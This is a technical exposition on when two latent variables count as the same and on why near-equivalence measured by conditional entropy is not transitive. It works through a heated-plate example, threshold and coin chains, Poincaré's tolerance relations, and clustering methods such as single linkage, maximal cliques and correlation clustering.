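# Approximate isomorphism between latent variables and why near-equivalence is not transitive

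## What does it mean for two latent variables to be the same?

A latent variable, or latent, is a variable that is not directly observed and that a model uses to explain its observables, the variables it predicts and whose values people can see. In educational testing, for instance, the observables are a pupil's right and wrong answers, and the latent is the pupil's ability. Two people who model the same data often end up with latents that look different. Sometimes the latents differ only in name, because every value of one translates into a value of the other and back again without loss. Such latents are isomorphic. More commonly, the translation nearly always works, and the latents are only approximately isomorphic.

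Exact isomorphism sorts latents into classes, and we can treat everything in a class as a single object. Approximate isomorphism does not give us such classes, because it is not transitive. A latent A can be close to B, and B close to C, while A is far from C.

### A plate and two sensors

Suppose a metal plate is hot on half of all mornings and cold on the rest, and its temperature is measured only by two sensors. Each sensor reports "high" or "low" and is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the other's. The observables are the two readings, X1 and X2. One model of them contains a latent A with the values {hot, cold}, and another contains a latent B with the values {0, 1}, where 1 corresponds to hot and 0 to cold. The readings agree on 82% of mornings, while those of two unrelated sensors would agree on only 50%. Either latent explains the difference, because the readings are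 independent given the state of the plate.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. It is defined as H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂(1/p(a)), summed over the values of A and measured in bits. For the plate, H(A) is 1 bit. If the plate were hot on only one morning in ten, H(A) would be 0.47 bits, because guessing "cold" would usually be right.

The conditional entropy H(A|X1) = Σ p(x) H(A|X1 = x) is the average number of bits still needed to specify A after learning X1. After a high reading the plate is hot with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A low reading leaves the same amount, so H(A|X1) = 0.47 bits. The drop from H(A) to H(A|X1) is the mutual information between the plate and the reading, which is 0.53 bits here. Knowing both readings reduces the remaining uncertainty to 0.26 bits. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number with positive weight is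 zero, so H(A|B) = 0 exactly when B determines A with probability one.

The KL divergence compares a true distribution P with an approximating distribution Q. It is the expected log-ratio D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), and it is zero only when P and Q are equal. Suppose Q models the two readings as independent fair coin tosses. Each of the four possible pairs of readings then has probability 0.25 under Q, while the true probabilities are 0.41 for each agreeing pair and 0.09 for each disagreeing pair. The divergence D(P‖Q) is 0.32 bits, but D(Q‖P) is 0.38, so the KL divergence is not symmetric. It also violates the triangle inequality, under which the distance from Q to R can't exceed the distance from Q to P plus the distance from P to R. Let R be the distribution for a better pair of sensors, each right 99% of the time. Then D(Q‖P) is 0.38 bits and D(P‖R) is 0.36, which add up to 0.74,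 but D(Q‖R) is 1.84.

Conditional entropy can be written as a KL divergence. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one modeller's latent is guaranteed to be a function of another's, and they measure every approximation by KL divergence. To test whether B determines A, they take two identical copies of A and compare the true distribution, in which the copies always agree, with one that draws each copy independently from P(A|B). The log-ratio of the two distributions reduces to log(1/P(a|b)), and the KL divergence is its average, which is exactly H(A|B). For the plate and its first sensor, this again gives 0.47 bits.

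### Exact isomorphism and its classes

Two latents A and B are isomorphic when H(A|B) = H(B|A) = 0. Each then determines the other with probability one, and the values that occur match one-to-one, as when hot always occurs with 1 and cold with 0. The definition requires a joint distribution for A and B, since H(A|B) is undefined without one. Two variables can have equal entropy without being isomorphic. *A Group Theoretic Model for Information* (Li and Chong, 2007) gives the example of four equally likely outcomes a, b, c and d. One variable separates {a, b} from {c, d}, and another separates {a, c} from {b, d}. Each has an entropy of one bit, but knowing the value of one gives no information about the other.

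Exact isomorphism is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because H(A|A) = 0, and symmetric because the definition treats A and B alike. It is also transitive. Suppose a German-speaking modeller adds a latent C with the values {heiß, kalt}. If one function maps the values of C to those of B, and another maps the values of B to those of A, then applying them in turn maps C to A, so heiß becomes 1 and then hot. A can be mapped back to C through B in the same way. Neither step introduces any error, so the combined mapping is also exact.

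The equivalence class of A is the set of all latents isomorphic to A. Two classes are either identical or disjoint, because a shared member would make every latent in one isomorphic to every latent in the other. The quotient is the set of these classes. {hot, cold}, {0, 1} and {heiß, kalt} all correspond to the same element of the quotient.

This makes it possible to count distinct variables, even though there are infinitely many ways to label the state of a plate. A variable with finitely many values only divides the possible outcomes into groups, and Li and Chong identify each class with one such division, a partition of the sample space. The number of partitions of n outcomes is the nth Bell number. The plate and its two sensors have eight joint outcomes, so there are 4,140 distinct variables on them.

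One can also use a fixed rule to pick a single latent, called the canonical representative, to stand for its class. For the plate, the rule might use the labels 0 and 1 and give 1 to the value that makes a high reading more likely. Statisticians do something similar with continuous latents. In *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, Cui and Xu (2026) require the latent to have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance. This rules out shifting and stretching the latent, but one can still rotate it without changing any prediction, so they compare parameters with a distance that ignores rotations. Practitioners who want a single answer also select the rotation with the simplest structure.

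We can also speak of "the" latent, because H(A), H(A|X1) and the independence of the readings given A all stay the same when B replaces A. A statement about any of them therefore applies to the whole class, whichever labels the modeller chose.

Some dispute that labels are irrelevant. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to divide the information that several sources give about a target into shared and separate parts. One difficult case is a target that copies two independent source bits. It seems obvious that the sources share no information about the target when it is regarded as a pair, but this is no longer obvious when it is regarded as a single variable with four arbitrary labels. A measure that is invariant under relabelling must give the same answer for both descriptions. The quotient can likewise discard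 useful structure in latents. A temperature in degrees and the same temperature scrambled by a fixed code belong to one class, though only the first has its values in a useful order.

Some researchers therefore allow fewer translations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of classifiers that includes language models, and counts two models as equivalent only if an invertible linear map connects their internal representations. This is also an equivalence relation, with its own classes and quotient. Under a mild condition on the models, each class corresponds to exactly one set of predictions.

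### Shannon's lattice of information

Claude Shannon arrived at this quotient a few years after he founded information theory in 1948. His original theory measures how much information a variable carries but does not define the information itself, so two unrelated fair coins carry the same amount. In *The lattice theory of information*, Shannon (1953) wanted to address communication problems with several sources operating at once, where it matters which information each source has. He defined the information in a process as whatever all its reversible re-encodings have in common, a definition that Li and Chong quote. For random variables, this is the equivalence class of variables that determine one another.

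Shannon then ordered the classes, placing A above B when A determines B, that is, when H(B|A) = 0. This relation is a partial order on classes but not on raw variables. The variables {hot, cold} and {0, 1} each stand above the other without being identical, which a partial order forbids, but they belong to the same class. The constants, which every variable determines, are at the bottom of the order, and the variable that records the full outcome is at the top. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (2024) supplies the proofs that Shannon's short note left out.

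Any two classes also have a join, the least informative class that determines both, and a meet, the most informative class that both determine. An order with these two operations is called a lattice. The join is the pair. For example, if F is a fair coin toss independent of everything else, then neither A nor F determines the other, and their join (A, F) has 2 bits.

The meet of A and X1 is a constant, even though their mutual information is 0.53 bits. Every combination of plate and reading has positive probability, so any variable computable from the plate alone and also from the reading alone must take the same value throughout. The meet would still be constant if the sensor erred only once in a million mornings, and it becomes the full bit only when the sensor is perfect. Li and Chong trace the general point to Gács and Körner, who showed that common information in this sense can be far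 less than mutual information. Shannon's order depends only on whether one variable determines another, not on how nearly it does so.

### Two senses of sameness

A third modeller uses the latent A′ = (A, F), the state of the plate together with the coin. Its values are (hot, heads), (hot, tails), (cold, heads) and (cold, tails). A′ determines A, so H(A|A′) = 0, but A gives no information about the coin, so H(A′|A) = 1 bit. The two latents are therefore not isomorphic, and A′ is strictly above A in Shannon's lattice.

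But the coin adds no information about the readings. When the state is hot, the probability of a high reading is 0.9, whether the coin is heads, tails or unknown. Someone who bets on the first reading wins 90% of the time with either A or A′. Each variable also has 0.74 bits of mutual information with the two readings together.

This is a second sense of sameness, in which two latents can carry the same information about the observables without determining each other. The theory goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, and *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) restates it for random variables. Let X stand for the observables. Y is at least as informative about X as Z if, in every decision problem where the reward depends on X and the chosen action, an agent who sees Y can expect to do at least as well as one who sees Z. By Blackwell's theorem, this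 holds exactly when one can use Y and fresh randomness to generate a variable that has the same joint distribution with X as Z does. For A and A′, the condition holds in both directions. One can imitate A′ from A by tossing a fresh coin, which will disagree with F half the time, but no reading depends on either of them. One can get A from A′ by discarding the coin.

Latents that can imitate each other in this way also form equivalence classes, which are larger than the classes of isomorphic latents. Isomorphic latents always carry the same information about the observables, but appending an independent fair coin flip to a latent preserves that information and produces a latent that is not isomorphic to the original. The coin flip alone is equivalent to a constant at the bottom of Blackwell's order, although it is one bit above a constant in Shannon's lattice. Comparing latents in this way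 also requires only the joint distribution of each latent with X, so it works even for latents in separate models with no specified joint distribution over both.

Which sense is right depends on the use. If a latent matters only for what it predicts, equal information about the observables is enough. Translating between models requires more, because someone who reads the value of A off one model and wants the value of A′ in another will get the coin wrong on half of all mornings, however well both models predict. Wentworth and Lorell need one latent to be a function of the other, and this report uses "isomorphic" in that stricter sense.

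### Why exact matches hardly ever occur

All of this requires conditional entropies of exactly zero, which fitted models do not achieve. Nielsen and colleagues observe that independently trained models will almost never make exactly the same predictions, even when trained on the same data, so the theorem that would relate their representations does not apply. Similar predictions are not enough, because two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even when no linear map brings their representations close.

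Internal features vary as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained networks that describe a language model's internal activity using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. When they changed only the random seed, just 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B recurred across runs. Part of this variation may be a looser kind of relabelling, in which each run picks different axes for the same subspace. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that don't recur matter little individually and tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur.

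More data would not always help. Cui and Xu study models of yes-or-no responses that leave the latent's distribution free. They prove that almost every setting of the parameters has other settings arbitrarily close to it that predict exactly the same observables if the latent's distribution is adjusted to compensate. This ambiguity does not reach zero with finitely many observables, but under regularity conditions it shrinks faster than any inverse power of their number.

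In the plate example, suppose the second modeller estimates B from data and gets it wrong on one morning in a hundred, equally often in each direction. Then H(A|B) and H(B|A) are both 0.08 bits. For practical purposes A and B are the same latent, but the quotient puts them in different classes, just as it does A and the coin. The obvious remedy is to choose a small tolerance ε and call two latents the same, or ε-isomorphic, when neither conditional entropy exceeds ε. This relation is still reflexive and symmetric, but it is no longer transitive.

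## Why is being nearly the same not transitive?

When two latents are ε-isomorphic, someone who knows either one needs at most ε more bits, on average, to specify the other. Wentworth and Lorell likewise call two latents approximately isomorphic when each has bounded entropy given the other. Translating from one latent to a second and then to a third loses nothing if both translations are exact, but if both are approximate, their errors may add up.

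### How far two small steps can lead

For any three latents A, B and C with a joint distribution,

H(A|C) ≤ H(A|B) + H(B|C).

Suppose someone who knows C specifies B and then A. Specifying both takes at least as many bits as specifying A alone, so H(A|C) ≤ H(A,B|C). The bits for both are the bits for B plus the bits still needed for A once B is known, so H(A,B|C) = H(B|C) + H(A|B,C). Knowing C as well as B cannot raise the average uncertainty about A, so H(A|B,C) ≤ H(A|B). Together, these give H(A|C) ≤ H(A|B) + H(B|C).

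*Selectivity in Probabilistic Causality* (2011), a study of which inputs influence which random outputs, contains this short proof. *A Metric Between Probability Distributions on Finite Sets of Different Cardinalities* (2011) calls the result a one-sided triangle inequality, because it holds for each direction of translation separately. Unlike conditional entropy, KL divergences do not satisfy such an inequality in general.

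If A is ε-isomorphic to B, and B to C, then A and C are 2ε-isomorphic. By the same reasoning, a latent reached after k such steps is kε-isomorphic to the first. Computer scientists use a similar rule when they compare probabilistic systems. They call two states ε-bisimilar, roughly, when the states have the same label and their possible moves match up to a probability of ε. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) describes such relations as "additive in their tolerances" instead of transitive.

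All this sets a ceiling on the drift. It does not show that any drift takes place, and for that one needs examples.

### Moving a threshold

Suppose the temperature of the plate varies continuously. Let U be the share of mornings when the plate is colder than it is today, so that U is uniform on [0,1]. A modeller who classifies the plate as "hot" or "not hot" must choose a threshold t. The latent T(t) is "yes" when U exceeds t and "no" otherwise. One modeller chooses 0.50, another 0.51 and a third 0.52.

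Take two thresholds s < t. If T(t) is yes, then T(s) is certainly yes. If T(t) is no, which happens with probability t, then T(s) is yes with probability (t − s)/t. Write h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is yes with probability p. Then

H(T(s)|T(t)) = t · h((t − s)/t),

and the same reasoning in the other direction gives H(T(t)|T(s)) = (1 − s) · h((t − s)/(1 − s)).

For the thresholds 0.50 and 0.51, both conditional entropies are 0.071 bits. For 0.51 and 0.52, they are 0.071 and 0.070 bits, and for 0.50 and 0.52, both are about 0.12 bits. With a tolerance of ε = 0.08, the first modeller's latent counts as the same as the second's, and the second's counts as the same as the third's, but the first's does not count as the same as the third's, so the relation is not transitive.

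A longer chain of small steps can connect latents that are clearly different. Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 takes forty steps of 0.01, each within 0.08 bits. But someone who knows T(0.50) still needs 0.36 bits to specify T(0.90), and someone who knows T(0.90) needs 0.89 bits to specify T(0.50). The first number is smaller because T(0.50) determines T(0.90) on the colder half of all mornings, whereas T(0.90) is "no" on nine mornings in ten, and on those mornings T(0.50) is almost equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

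The ceiling for forty steps is 40 × 0.08 = 3.2 bits, and adding up the actual errors of the steps towards T(0.50) gives 3.02. Both figures are far above 0.89, and useless besides, since a yes-or-no latent never needs more than one bit. Keeping track of what the proof threw away shows where the excess comes from. With nothing discarded, the inequality becomes an equation:

H(A|C) = H(A|B) + H(B|C) − H(B|A,C) − I(A;C|B).

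The term H(B|A,C) is the uncertainty left about the middle latent when both ends are known. The term I(A;C|B) is the information that A and C still share when B is known. For thresholds it is zero, because the middle answer always determines at least one of the outer ones, so only the first term contributes. Between 0.50 and 0.52, the ends don't determine the middle answer on 2% of mornings. On those mornings it is a fair coin toss, so the sum of the two errors exceeds the error between the ends by 0.02 bits. Over forty steps, U lies between the end thresholds on 40% of mornings, and identifying which of the forty intervals contains it then takes log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits. This information, which describes only the latents between the ends, averages 2.13 bits over all mornings, exactly the difference between the summed step errors (3.02) and the direct error (0.89).

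Smaller steps make the estimate worse. With four hundred steps of 0.001 over the same range, the errors add up to 4.35 bits, and the total grows without limit as the steps shrink, even though the ends of the chain stay the same.

### Adding a coin

Other chains reach the ceiling exactly. Let L₀ be A, the state of the plate, and let each new modeller append one coin toss to the previous latent, so that Lₖ consists of A and the first k tosses. The tosses are independent of A and of each other. Each lands heads with a probability of about 0.56%, which gives it an entropy of 0.05 bits.

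Each latent determines the one before it and takes 0.05 bits to specify given that one, so neighbours are ε-isomorphic at ε = 0.05. But L₂ takes 0.10 bits to specify given L₀, and L₂₀ takes 20 × 0.05 = 1 bit, which is exactly kε for k = 20. The plate and the plate with a fair coin attached also differed by 1 bit, and no one would call those two latents the same. The difference is not capped at one bit here either, and with two hundred coins it is ten bits.

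In this case, both subtracted terms in the equation above are zero. The middle latent is part of the longer one, so no uncertainty about it remains once the longer one is known. The shorter latent is part of the middle one, so it shares no further information once the middle one is known. The general condition for the bound to be tight is that each step adds new information and the later latents retain it. In the threshold chain, the later latents lose most of the distinctions made by the earlier ones, so the errors overlap.

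As with the fair coin, none of this affects the predictions, so a modeller who checked only the predictions would never notice that the latent variable had changed along the chain.

### Counting bits and counting mistakes

The failure of transitivity might come from defining sameness with entropy, in which case a simpler definition could be transitive. Under one such definition, A and B are the same when some function of A equals B and some function of B equals A, each with probability at least 1 − δ. The online post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines approximate determination by conditional entropy and leaves open, in a footnote, whether this implies that such a function exists.

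For latents A and B with finitely many values, a small H(A|B) means that A can be guessed from B with little chance of error. Hellman and Raviv (1970) proved in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that the best guess is wrong with probability at most ½H(A|B), with the entropy in bits. In *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, Sason and Verdú (2017) also credit the bound to Baladová and to Chu and Chueh.

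Suppose first that A is a yes-or-no latent and has probability p of being "yes" given what B shows. The best guess then errs with probability min(p, 1 − p). This is never more than h(p)/2, because the curve h(p)/2 is concave and meets the two straight segments of min(p, 1 − p) at 0, ½ and 1. Averaging over the values of B shows that the overall chance of error is at most half the conditional entropy of A given B. For latents with more values, Hellman and Raviv merge the likeliest value with another value, of probability a, which lowers the chance of error by a. By the yes-or-no case, identifying which of the two merged values occurred takes at least 2a bits on average. Splitting them again therefore raises half the entropy by at least a and the chance of error by exactly a, so the inequality continues to hold as values are added one by one.

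If two latents are ε-isomorphic with ε = 0.08, the best guess of either one from the other is wrong at most 4% of the time. The error rate can reach 4%, for example when B determines A on 92% of mornings and leaves two equally likely values on the other 8%. The conditional entropy of A given B is then 0.08 bits, and the best guess of A is wrong on 4% of mornings.

In the opposite direction the tool is Fano's inequality, which *Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime* (2026) describes as the most common means of proving limits on communication. If A has M possible values and the guess is wrong with probability δ, then

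H(A|B) ≤ h(δ) + δ log₂(M − 1).

For a yes-or-no latent the second term vanishes, and an error rate of 1% allows at most 0.08 bits. With a million values the same error rate allows up to 0.28 bits, and with 2¹⁰⁰ values up to 1.08. *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability* (Feder and Merhav, 1994) shows that these limits are reached when one value is very likely and all the others are equally likely. In the rare cases when the guess fails, nothing then indicates which other value is correct, so with 2¹⁰⁰ values it takes about a hundred bits to identify it.

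The implication fails when there are infinitely many values. Sakai (2018), in *Fano-Type Inequalities Based on General Conditional Information Measures over Countably Infinite Alphabets*, points out that the bound diverges as M grows, and that the probability of error can tend to zero while the conditional entropy stays infinite. For example, let the latent be 0 with probability 1 − 1/n, and otherwise a whole number k ≥ 2 with probability proportional to 1/(k (log k)²). Someone who always guesses 0 is wrong with probability 1/n, but the entropy is infinite for every n. Low entropy is therefore the stricter standard, and a low error rate guarantees it only when the number of values is limited.

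The two standards can also disagree about which latents are closer. Guessing from L₀ that all twenty coins came up tails is wrong about L₂₀ on only 11% of mornings, although the two latents are a full bit apart. Guessing T(0.50) from T(0.90) is wrong on 40% of mornings, although those latents are only 0.89 bits apart. Which standard to prefer depends on whether it matters more how often a translation fails or how much information it takes to repair it.

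But neither is transitive. If one function recovers B from C except with probability δ, and another recovers A from B except with probability δ, then applying them in turn recovers A from C except with probability at most 2δ. The thresholds near 0.50 reach this bound, since neighbours disagree on 1% of mornings and the outer two on 2%. A tolerance of δ = 0.01 therefore holds between neighbours but fails between the outer two, just as ε = 0.08 did.

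### Tolerance relations

Henri Poincaré described the same failure in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), long before anyone applied it to latents. He cited experiments in which people compared weights by hand. A weight A of 10 grams felt the same as a weight B of 11 grams, and B felt the same as a weight C of 12 grams, but people could easily tell A from C. He wrote the result as A = B, B = C, A < C, and called it the formula of the "physical continuum". Poincaré considered this an intolerable contradiction, and thought people had invented the mathematical continuum to remove it. In the mathematical continuum, A and B are different numbers even if no one can feel the difference. Similarly, the exact classes of latents put T(0.50), T(0.51) and T(0.52) in three different classes, however hard it is to distinguish neighbours using data.

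Such a relation is now called a tolerance relation, which is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive. According to *Tolerance spaces* (2012), the mathematician E. C. Zeeman coined the term "tolerance space" in 1961 in work on visual perception, without mentioning Poincaré. The standard example, given in Fofanova's encyclopedia entry *Tolerance*, relates any two points less than a fixed distance ε apart. Another example relates binary strings that differ in at most one digit, so 000 is related to 001, and 001 to 011, but 000 is not related to 011.

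Sossinsky (1986), in *Tolerance Space Theory and Some Applications*, calls the missing transitivity "the crux of the matter" and builds a theory around it. He defines the k-fold version of a tolerance, which relates two points when a chain of k steps joins them. For ε-isomorphism, the composition bound implies that any two latents related in this k-fold sense are kε-isomorphic. The converse can fail, because two latents may be within 2ε of each other with no candidate latent within ε of both. Sossinsky also defines what it means for two tolerance spaces to be nearly the same, and this relation is again only a tolerance. He notes that if one space resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the first and third often resemble each other when their tolerances are doubled, but this is not a theorem.

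ε-isomorphism is transitive on some collections of latents. This is consistent with calling it a tolerance relation, because every equivalence relation is also a tolerance relation.

### When a gap restores transitivity

Let d(A,B) be the larger of H(A|B) and H(B|A). This is the smallest ε at which A and B are ε-isomorphic. *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (2025) obtains a distance between the states of probabilistic systems in the same manner, by taking the infimum of the tolerances at which two states are ε-bisimilar. Since the one-sided inequality holds in both directions, d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C). (The variation of information adds the two conditional entropies where d takes the larger.)

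If no pair in a collection of candidate latents has a distance greater than ε and at most 2ε, then ε-isomorphism is an equivalence relation on that collection. When d(A,B) ≤ ε and d(B,C) ≤ ε, d(A,C) is at most 2ε, and since no distance lies in the excluded range, it is at most ε. Repeating this argument at each step shows that a chain of k steps ends within ε of its start, rather than only within kε.

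Two modellers estimate the state, A, of the earlier plate that is hot on half of all mornings. Each errs on one morning in a hundred, equally often in each direction and independently of the other. Each estimate is 0.081 bits from A, but the estimates disagree with each other on 1.98% of mornings, which puts them 0.14 bits apart. Three more modellers use A and the two estimates as their latents, but each appends the same fair coin, which puts their latents at least one bit from all of the first three. At ε = 0.10 transitivity fails, because both estimates match A but not each other. At ε = 0.15 it holds, since no distance lies between 0.15 and 0.30. The six latents then fall into two classes, with the coin and without it.

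Raising the tolerance restored transitivity here. Lowering it to 0.05 also yields an equivalence relation, but only because no two of the six latents then count as the same. This tolerance violates the gap condition, since the distance 0.081 lies between 0.05 and 0.10, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In any finite collection, once ε is below the smallest distance between latents that are not isomorphic, ε-isomorphism is the same as exact isomorphism. For example, among the 4,140 distinct variables on the joint outcomes of the plate and its two sensors, the smallest possible difference between two variables is whether they distinguish the two rarest outcomes, in which both sensors are wrong. These outcomes have probability 0.005 each, so the difference is 0.01 bits, and no two variables count as the same at a tolerance below that.

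### Why a smaller tolerance does not help

When the candidates form a continuum, there is no smallest nonzero distance between them, so choosing a smaller ε does not make the relation transitive. If a chain has steps of at most ε but ends more than ε from its starting point A, it contains a first latent C that is more than ε from A. The latent B just before C is within ε of both A and C, so being within ε is not transitive.

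The thresholds give a counterexample to transitivity for every tolerance below one bit. A hundred steps of 0.005 lead from T(0.50) to T(1.00), with an error of less than 0.05 bits at each step. But T(1.00) is always "no", so it carries no information, while T(0.50) carries a full bit. Shorter steps work for smaller tolerances. At ε = 0.001, the thresholds 0.50000, 0.50007 and 0.50014 behave as 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 did at ε = 0.08, with neighbours inside the tolerance and the outer pair, at 0.0019 bits, outside it.

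Poincaré considered the same objection, using a microscope as his example. He wrote that a better instrument separates A from B but also reveals a new term D between them that no one can distinguish from either. He then defined a continuum of sensations as a system in which one can pass from any element to any other through a series of neighbours, each indistinguishable from the one before. Families of latents that depend on a real-valued quantity often have this form. The quantity may be a cut-off, as here, or an error rate. For example, an estimate of the plate's state that is wrong with probability q is h(q) bits from the truth, and this distance takes every value from zero to one bit as q goes from 0 to ½.

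## Can a non-transitive relation still be made into classes?

At a tolerance of ε = 0.08 bits, the latent A = T(0.50) is near B = T(0.51), and B is near C = T(0.52), but A is far from C. If we link every two latents that are near each other, a path connects A to C through B, but no link joins them directly. Links sort a finite collection into classes only if every two latents connected by a path are also linked directly. The gap condition would guarantee this, but these three latents violate it.

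Three latents can be partitioned in five ways, but none of them groups exactly the near pairs together. Any repair must therefore put a far pair in the same class, put a near pair in different classes, or not use a partition.

### Merging whatever a chain connects

The transitive closure of a relation is the smallest transitive relation that contains it. It puts two latents in one class whenever a chain of steps of at most ε connects them, so A, B and C form a single class. Every relation has exactly one transitive closure, and a computer can find it quickly by following links. But the resulting classes can be coarse. When the thresholds range continuously from 0.50 to 1.00, they all fall into one class at every positive tolerance, so T(0.50) counts as the same as the constant T(1.00). In the chain of coins, L₀ and L₂₀₀ likewise fall into one class, although they are ten bits apart.

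Statisticians call this repair single-linkage clustering. As ε grows, classes merge and never split, so the partitions at all tolerances form a tree. In the tree for our three thresholds, A and B merge at 0.0710 bits and C joins them at 0.0713. *A small course on indistinguishability operators* describes the same nesting in fuzzy logic, where a similarity relation gives each pair a degree of likeness between 0 and 1, and every cut-off yields a partition.

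The tree also defines a new distance u, the smallest tolerance at which two latents share a class. It equals the longest step in the best chain between them, and it satisfies

u(A,C) ≤ max(u(A,B), u(B,C)).

A distance with this property is an ultrametric. If two points are each within ε of a third, they are also within ε of each other, so nearness is transitive at every tolerance. Single linkage produces an ultrametric by understating distances. It sets u(A,C) to 0.0713 bits, while the true distance is 0.1223 bits.

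There is a good argument for single linkage all the same. Jon Kleinberg had proved in 2002 that no rule for turning distances into one partition meets three modest conditions. Multiplying all distances by the same number should not change the partition, every partition should be the outcome for some set of distances, and shrinking distances inside classes while stretching those between them should change nothing. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, considered rules that return a whole tree instead. They proved that single linkage is the only such rule that satisfies the following axioms:

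- Two points on their own merge at a tolerance equal to their distance.
- No two points merge at a tolerance below the smallest distance in the collection.
- If a map from one collection to another increases no distance, the images of two points merge at the same tolerance as the points themselves or at a lower one.

Two latents at distance δ would merge at tolerance δ if they were alone. Placing them in a larger collection increases no distance, so they merge there at δ or less, and a chain of latents merges by the time the tolerance reaches its longest step. Every permitted rule therefore merges latents at least as early as single linkage does. No permitted rule merges them earlier, because collapsing each single-linkage class at some tolerance r to a point increases no distance and leaves points that are all more than r apart. These points can't merge at r, so latents from different classes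 can't either.

The argument depends mostly on the axiom about maps, which is open to objection for latents. Adding a candidate to a collection doesn't increase any of the existing distances, so a new candidate may bring old ones together but can never separate them. While A and C are the only candidates, they belong to different classes at ε = 0.08. Once a third modeller proposes B, they belong to the same class, although neither has changed. Collecting more candidates makes this worse. Carlsson and Mémoli prove that the tree for a growing random sample converges, with probability one, to a tree that depends only on the region the sample comes from. If that region is a continuous range of thresholds, everything in the limiting tree merges at zero.

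Single linkage tolerates errors in the distances. If no estimated distance is off by more than η, then no merging tolerance is off by more than η, because the longest step of any chain changes by at most that much. Carlsson and Mémoli extend the result to collections of different sizes by showing that the distance between two trees never exceeds the distance between the collections that produced them. They use the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which is half the smallest worst-case change in distances over all ways of matching the points. However, a small error can still change the partition at one fixed tolerance. At ε = 0.0712, C is outside the class of A and B, but an error of 0.0001 bits would bring it in.

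Practitioners often avoid single linkage because it ignores how compact a class is. The chain of coins from L₀ to L₂₀ spans a full bit in steps of 0.05 bits. Suppose another twenty-one modellers each append a separate coin of the same bias to the state of the plate. Any two of their latents are 0.05 bits apart, so this group is compact. Single linkage still produces the same tree for both groups, merging everything at 0.05 bits.

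### Letting classes overlap

A stricter rule requires every two latents in a group to be near each other, and extends each group until no other latent can be added. Graph theorists call these groups maximal cliques. The three thresholds form two such cliques, {A, B} and {B, C}.

The list of cliques preserves the whole relation, because two latents are near each other exactly when some clique contains both. No two members of a clique are more than ε apart, however many candidates there are. But the cliques overlap, and B belongs to more than one. We therefore can't speak of "the" latent that B represents, and anything we compute from a class may have two values for B. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap accepted overlapping groups of this sort, which he called similarity circles, as De Clercq and Horsten note in *Closer* (2005).

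B is in only two cliques, but many latents are in far more. On the continuous range, the cliques near 0.50 are stretches about 0.012 wide, and every threshold belongs to infinitely many of them. Finite collections can also have an unmanageable number of cliques. For example, if thirty items are divided into ten groups of three, and two items are near each other exactly when they are in different groups, then each choice of one item from every group is a maximal clique. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such choices.

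Making the cliques disjoint requires assigning B to only one of them. A common method, complete linkage, merges two groups only when their most distant members are within the tolerance. A and B are 0.0003 bits closer together than B and C, so A and B merge first, at 0.0710 bits, and C joins them only when the tolerance reaches 0.1223 bits.

A small change in the thresholds can change this outcome. Lowering each one by 0.01, to 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, makes the middle latent equally far from both neighbours, by symmetry. The usual algorithm breaks such a tie by the order in which the latents are listed, so its classes depend on an arbitrary choice. Carlsson and Mémoli use a version that ignores the order and merges all tied groups at once, which puts the three latents together at 0.071 bits. The tolerance at which the outer two merge therefore falls from 0.122 to 0.071 bits, although no distance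 has changed by more than 0.0006 bits. Their example has three points at distances 1, 1 and 2. Lengthening the second and third distances even slightly moves the last merger from 1 to slightly above 2. Average linkage, which compares groups by their mean distance, has the same defect.

### Making the fewest mistakes

We can also compare partitions by counting their mistakes. A mistake is a near pair placed in different classes or a far pair placed in the same class. The counts for the five partitions of the three thresholds are as follows.

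| Partition | Near pairs separated | Far pairs merged | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B}, {C} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A}, {B, C} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| {A, C}, {B} | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Three partitions tie for best, so this repair does not give a unique answer. They also have little in common, since one puts everything in a single class and the other two group B with different items.

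The best partition can change when a new candidate is added. If we add the threshold 0.53 as D, which is near C but far from A and B, then {A, B} and {C, D} becomes the only best partition, with one mistake. Someone who had earlier chosen {A} and {B, C} would have to separate B and C, although neither B, C nor the distance between them has changed.

Zahn posed this problem in 1964, in *Approximating Symmetric Relations by Equivalence Relations*. Bansal, Blum and Chawla later gave it its modern form, correlation clustering. Each pair of items is labeled similar or dissimilar, and the goal is to find the partition that disagrees with the fewest labels. The number of classes is not fixed in advance. García-Soriano and Schohn (2026), in *Approximate Dual Separation for the Cluster LP*, introduce the problem with an object that, like B, is similar to two others that are dissimilar to each other.

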